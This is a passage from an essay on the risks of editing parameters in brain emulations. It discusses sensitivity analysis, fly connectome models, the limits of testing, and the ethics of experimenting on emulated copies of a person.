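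Another approach is to keep the trait within the range found in healthy brains. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue that enhancement could greatly affect human life even if everyone stayed within the normal human range. Their argument is about benefits, but the normal range also offers some protection, because healthy brains already work with those values.

The protection is limited because those brains also differ in other ways. A value copied from one healthy brain could fail in another, as with the sodium conductance in the crab neuron models described earlier.

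### Side effects and the wrong goal

A change can improve one function and damage another. A stronger relay synapse in the rat might transmit more information but no longer favour the pairs of spikes that later cells may rely on. Doogie mice, a genetically engineered strain, had better memories but were also more sensitive to pain, which memory tests alone would not have revealed.

The goal may also be wrong for the person. Suppose scarce energy has limited the sensitivity of a circuit that detects threats. With ample energy, a more sensitive circuit would detect threats better and improve survival, but an editor who raised the sensitivity might make an emulated person constantly afraid.

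### What "safe" means

A "safe" change could mean one that doesn't harm the brain's functions, one that doesn't harm the person's character, or one that someone could undo, and these are separate questions.

A change is safe for function if the brain still does everything it needs to do about as well as before, in all the conditions it is likely to meet. A higher score on the task that motivated the change is not enough to show this. For a relay synapse, researchers would also need to check vision in dim light, during movement and after long use, and any other abilities that depend on the synapse's signals.

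A change is safe for character if it leaves the person's memories, values and dispositions the same, apart from differences they understood and wanted beforehand. Fabiano (2018) argues in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* that altering fundamental dispositions could weaken a person's psychological unity over time. For example, someone who hopes to live in a more co-operative society gets only part of what they wanted if a radically altered version of them lives there instead.

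Two dispositions may also be linked, so that changing one changes the other. Fabiano describes a model of Palaeolithic groups by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, in which co-operation within a group could evolve only together with hostility to outsiders. Fabiano also cites evidence that the hormone oxytocin increases both generosity and favouritism towards one's own group. Making an emulated brain more sensitive to oxytocin might therefore make the emulated person kinder to friends and less fair to strangers. The oxytocin evidence is more relevant than the model, because two dispositions that evolved together need not depend on the same mechanism today.

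A change is reversible if someone can undo both the change and its consequences. An operator can save an emulated brain's complete state before a change and restore it later, but this would also erase the person's memories of everything since the save. Resetting only the changed parameter would preserve those memories, but any synapses that had adapted to the new value might no longer suit the old one.

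The person may also not want to undo the change. Fabiano imagines a man who takes a drug to become less aggressive. Afterwards he feels less outrage at world poverty and does less about it. Before taking the drug, he would have wanted to reverse this effect, but now he thinks such outrage is too close to violence. He might want a stronger dose, because his remaining aggression now seems worse to him.

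This concern is serious for parameters that influence what a person values, but probably minor for a synapse early in the visual pathway. A person could decide in advance who may order a reversal, but if the change had altered their values, following that decision might mean overruling the person who now exists.

### Is a functional optimum always unsafe to change?

Changing a parameter that is already at its functional optimum cannot improve the function, so there is less reason to take the risk, but the change is not necessarily dangerous. In the original two-parameter example, where k is 1, lowering a from 10 to 9 while b stays at 10 reduces performance by 1.1 points, and lowering both to 9 reduces it by only 0.1. Raising a alone from 4 to 10, away from a compromise, reduces it by 32.4. The harm depends on how far the parameter moves and how steeply performance falls, and knowing whether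 the trait is a compromise doesn't tell us either.

People may also want less of a function that works well. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that sexual jealousy and anxiety may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Even if the circuits for these emotions were ideal for that purpose, with or without an energy limit, someone might reasonably choose to weaken them. Bostrom and Sandberg would first ask how the change might have reduced reproductive success, and whether the person could accept that effect. An emulated person might not mind losing an advantage in competing for mates, but could still need enough anxiety to avoid danger.

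A functional optimum with respect to energy can also change for other reasons. For example, the filters behind the rods in the retina suit the rods' noise. If an emulation left out that noise, different filters would work better, and keeping the original ones could make its night vision worse than necessary.

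## What could be learned by changing parameters in the simulation itself?

Tests on a brain emulation could show how steeply performance falls when one parameter changes, which evolutionary evidence rarely shows. A researcher could save the emulation's state, change one parameter, replay the same scene and compare the results, then restore the saved state and try another value. The results would be direct evidence about the emulation, but they would be evidence about the living brain only if the emulation responds to changes as the brain would.

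### How far brain emulation has come

As of December 2026, there is no human brain emulation to run such tests on. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues described work on mice and humans as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped down to its synapses by then was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In a human sample of similar size, researchers had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an Allen Institute article about the 2025 report, says a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

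Work on the fruit fly is much further along. In 2024 researchers published the wiring map, or connectome, of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners released a map of a male's entire central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

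Several groups have connected these maps to simulated bodies. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of the female brain making a virtual fly walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections. After the release of the male map, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", after looking for the code behind these videos and finding that most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

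A more careful model followed in November 2026. *Scientists Use a Brain Map to Predict a Virtual Fly's Movements* (Xu Yue, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a team at Janelia linked each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. When the team prompted the fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like that seen in living flies. Activating those neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn.

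### Finding the combinations that matter

Researchers usually find out which parameters of a model matter through sensitivity analysis, in which they perturb the parameters and measure how much the output changes. Suppose a synapse has n packets of transmitter ready and releases each with probability p, so that it releases n·p packets on average. Doubling n alone doubles the output, but doubling n and halving p leaves it the same. A researcher who changed one parameter at a time would find that both matter equally, but would miss that the output depends only on their product.

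To find such combinations, researchers measure how the output responds when parameters change together. If χ² is the average squared change in the output, they calculate

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 \chi^2}{\partial \log\theta_j\;\partial \log\theta_k}$$

for every pair of parameters θ. The logarithms make the changes proportional, so that doubling counts the same for every parameter. The resulting table of numbers, the Hessian matrix, has eigenvectors, which are particular combinations of parameters, and each has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the output responds to that combination. For the synapse, with the output also on a logarithmic scale, the eigenvalue is 4 for raising a and b together and 0 for raising one while lowering the other. Researchers call combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy.

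Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, applied this method to 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling inside cells. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. Because the eigenvalues measure squared changes in output, the sloppiest combination of parameters in these models could change more than a thousand times as far as the stiffest for the same effect on the output.

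The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly between the extremes, with no clear cutoff between important and unimportant combinations. Most combinations also involved many parameters. If neural models are similar, as Bauer and colleagues' model of the crab circuit suggests, an editor could not simply divide the parameters into those that are safe to change and those that are not.

One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to a growth factor. Researchers fitted its 48 parameters to 68 measurements. The plausible range of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made useful predictions about new interventions. Measuring the parameters separately would have been less effective, because one imprecise value can ruin the predictions. An emulation fitted to a brain's overall activity might likewise behave well even if many of its ion channel densities were wrong.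 Such an emulation would be a poor guide to whether the real densities are compromises.

### From sensitivity to a verdict

Gutenkunst and colleagues counted every change in a model's behaviour, whether it would help or harm the cell. An editor wants to know how a change affects performance, which is the benefit B in the general formula. In an emulation, a researcher could move one parameter slightly up and down, keep the others fixed, and measure how B changes.

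| Effect of small changes on performance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Falls in both directions | The value is the best for the function, given the other parameters |
| Rises in one direction and falls in the other | Something other than the function held the value back |
| Hardly changes in either direction | The exact value matters little for this function |

This test does not require the cost weight λ, which is hard to estimate in animals. However, it would not identify the constraint, because scarce energy, development and genetic drift could each leave a parameter at a value where a small change improves performance.

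The test can also give the wrong answer when parameters have to match. In the invented two-parameter neuron described earlier, it would correctly suggest that something limited *a*. But changing *b* alone in either direction makes performance worse, so *b* would look like a functional optimum, although it should rise along with *a*. The researcher would have to change both together to discover this.

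### One adjustable number for a fly's brain

Nobody has run the small-change test on a whole emulated brain, but *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on a simple model of the female fly's brain. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The wiring map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and each neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others.

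The team adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving cell's voltage. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

Of the 164 predictions the team could check against experiments, 91 per cent were right. That figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts, because one experiment was easy to predict. In it, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, and only 14 types made the proboscis lift. The model was right about 95 per cent of the types, but a rule that always predicted no movement would have been right about 87 per cent. Without this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent. The wiring clearly matters, though. The sugar neurons activated the motor neuron in every simulation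 with the correct connection strengths, but in only one out of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths at random.

Shiu and colleagues then changed the strength of the synapses throughout the brain:

| Change to the model | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| All synapses 30 per cent weaker | 85% |
| All synapses 30 per cent stronger | 88% |
| Inhibition 50 per cent weaker | 88% |
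| Inhibition 50 per cent stronger | 89% |

When the team weakened the synapses, they also made the sensory neurons fire faster to compensate, so weakening the synapses alone might do more damage than this result suggests. Even with the compensation, the neurons that detect water became much worse at activating the motor neuron.

Some predictions depended more on another assumption, that the transmitter glutamate inhibits a fly's neurons, although it can also excite them. When the team made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the light experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

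A parameter can also look unimportant because the model omits what it acts on. Neurons in this model fire only when something drives them, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. In living flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory cell, but activating Phantom alone in the model has no effect. In a sensitivity test of that situation, Phantom's synapses would seem unimportant, even though they affect feeding in real flies.

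### Parameters chosen to do the job well

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt with missing measurements by looking for properties that would make the circuit work well, rather than giving every neuron the same properties. Their model covers 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring map left 734 parameters unknown: how fast each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. The team used deep learning to adjust these until the network could estimate motion in video clips, and repeated the process to produce 50 models with the same wiring.

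They then compared the models with 26 earlier studies of real neurons, which they had not used in training. Experimenters had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming. The median prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32.

Training set these 734 values, so they are not evidence that the fly's neurons are optimal. Training moves each parameter towards a point where small changes no longer improve performance on the task. The small-change test would therefore tend to classify the parameters as functional optima or as unimportant, whatever their values are in a real fly. If the team had added a penalty for energy use to the training, some parameters would have looked like compromises instead.

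The training could not guarantee that the models would match the recordings. Models with the same wiring but random parameters poorly predicted which direction of motion each cell prefers, and training improved the predictions. This is some evidence that the real circuit is well suited to detecting motion, but it doesn't support any particular parameter value, since the 50 models reached similar scores with different values.

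Similar scores could also hide opposite behaviour. Cells of the type T4c respond to bright edges moving upwards in a real fly. The models fell into three groups:

| T4c cells in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| Have no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The group with reversed cells had an error only about 0.4 per cent higher than the correct group's. This is possible partly because the team trained each model together with its own decoder, a second network that turned the cells' activity into an estimate of motion. A decoder can learn that activity in a reversed cell means downward motion. In an emulated adult fly, the cells that receive T4c's signals would already respond to them as upward motion, so reversing T4c could do far more harm than these scores suggest.

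### What recordings and behaviour can settle

Recordings from even a few neurons can rule out many wrong models. In Lappalainen and colleagues' study, knowing T4c's preferred direction was enough to pick out the models that were also right about two cell types that inhibit it.

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) tested how well a network's wiring can be used to predict its activity. One artificial network, the teacher, stood for a brain whose wiring is known. A second network, the student, had the same wiring but was not given the properties of the teacher's neurons, such as how strongly they respond to input. Beiran's 2024 talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reported that wiring often fails to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a known task. But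 when Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the activity of the others well above chance. The predictions failed when the student did not have the teacher's wiring. The number of neurons they had to record depended on how complex the network's activity was and did not grow with the network's size.

Networks with the same activity, like those that produce the same stomach rhythm in different crabs, can still respond differently to the same edit. Suppose a real synapse has 10 packets and a release probability of 0.4, and its emulated version has 20 packets and a probability of 0.2. Both release four packets on average. If an editor raised the probability to 1, the real synapse would release 10 and the emulated one 20. To catch such errors, experimenters would need to alter neurons in living animals and check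 that the emulation responds in the same way to the same alterations. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting this kind of data because recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters.

Lifelike behaviour is even weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. They built it as a warning, since a worm has no legs and we can learn nothing about either animal from the model. Testing how a neural parameter affects walking in a model like this could be misleading, especially if the researchers retrained the translating network after each change, because the retraining might repair the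 damage before anyone measured it.

### What the tests could miss

A combination of parameters is sloppy only for the outputs that researchers measure. If a synapse goes from 10 packets with a release probability of 0.4 to 20 packets with a probability of 0.2, its average output stays at four packets, but the variance rises from 2.4 to 3.2 (for a packets with release probability b, the variance is a·b·(1 − b)). A test that tracked only the average would miss this change, even though it might make the animal's synapse less reliable.

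Test conditions also matter. In Shiu and colleagues' model, silencing a single neuron generally had the most effect when the sugar signal was weak. With a strong signal, other neurons could do the same job. Someone who tested only strong signals might conclude that the fly can do without a neuron it needs to find faint traces of food.

Rare situations are harder to cover. If an edit causes a failure in one situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A researcher would need to test about 30,000 situations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Deliberately searching for dangerous situations would be more efficient, but only for dangers someone has thought of.

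Detecting slow effects requires long simulations. Shiu and colleagues simulated one second of a fly's life in each run, which took about five minutes on a single processor thread. At that speed, simulating one day would take 300 days. Faster hardware would help, but there would still be a shortage of long recordings to check the results against. Zanichelli and colleagues found that recordings of large numbers of neurons typically last minutes to hours, at least a hundred times shorter than an animal's lifespan. Researchers could still compare an edited emulation with an unedited copy over a simulated year, but both might drift in ways that the living brain would not.

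Changes in memory or character might not show up on any test. A memory test can cover only events that someone has listed, and a person whose values have shifted slightly may answer a questionnaire the same way as before. Comparing edited and unedited copies of the person would also be difficult, because even two unedited copies would become different people as they had different experiences. The researcher would have to show that the edited copies differed from the unedited ones more than the unedited ones differed from each other.

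### Testing on copies of a person

Running 30,000 tests on an emulated person might mean creating 30,000 copies, frightening or hurting some of them, and deleting them all afterwards. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain, and treating it accordingly. On that view, a harmful test on a copy needs the same kind of justification as a harmful test on a person. Saving the original state beforehand doesn't protect the copy that goes through the test, only the original.

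Consent is complicated for the same reason. Someone could agree to the tests before being copied, but the copies would suffer the effects and might no longer agree. An edit could also change a copy's willingness to continue, which would make its consent after the edit hard to interpret.

Some people have expressed unease about the treatment of virtual flies. Mineault replies that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Even if that is true of today's very incomplete fly models, a detailed emulation of a human brain might be conscious.

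Researchers could avoid much of the problem by testing isolated circuits first. A simulated retina joined to a relay synapse could show whether a stronger synapse loses information in dim light, with no one there to suffer. But no isolated circuit could show whether an edit makes a person less kind or more anxious. Testing that would require an emulation complete enough to have a character, and the moral objection to experimenting is strongest for such an emulation.
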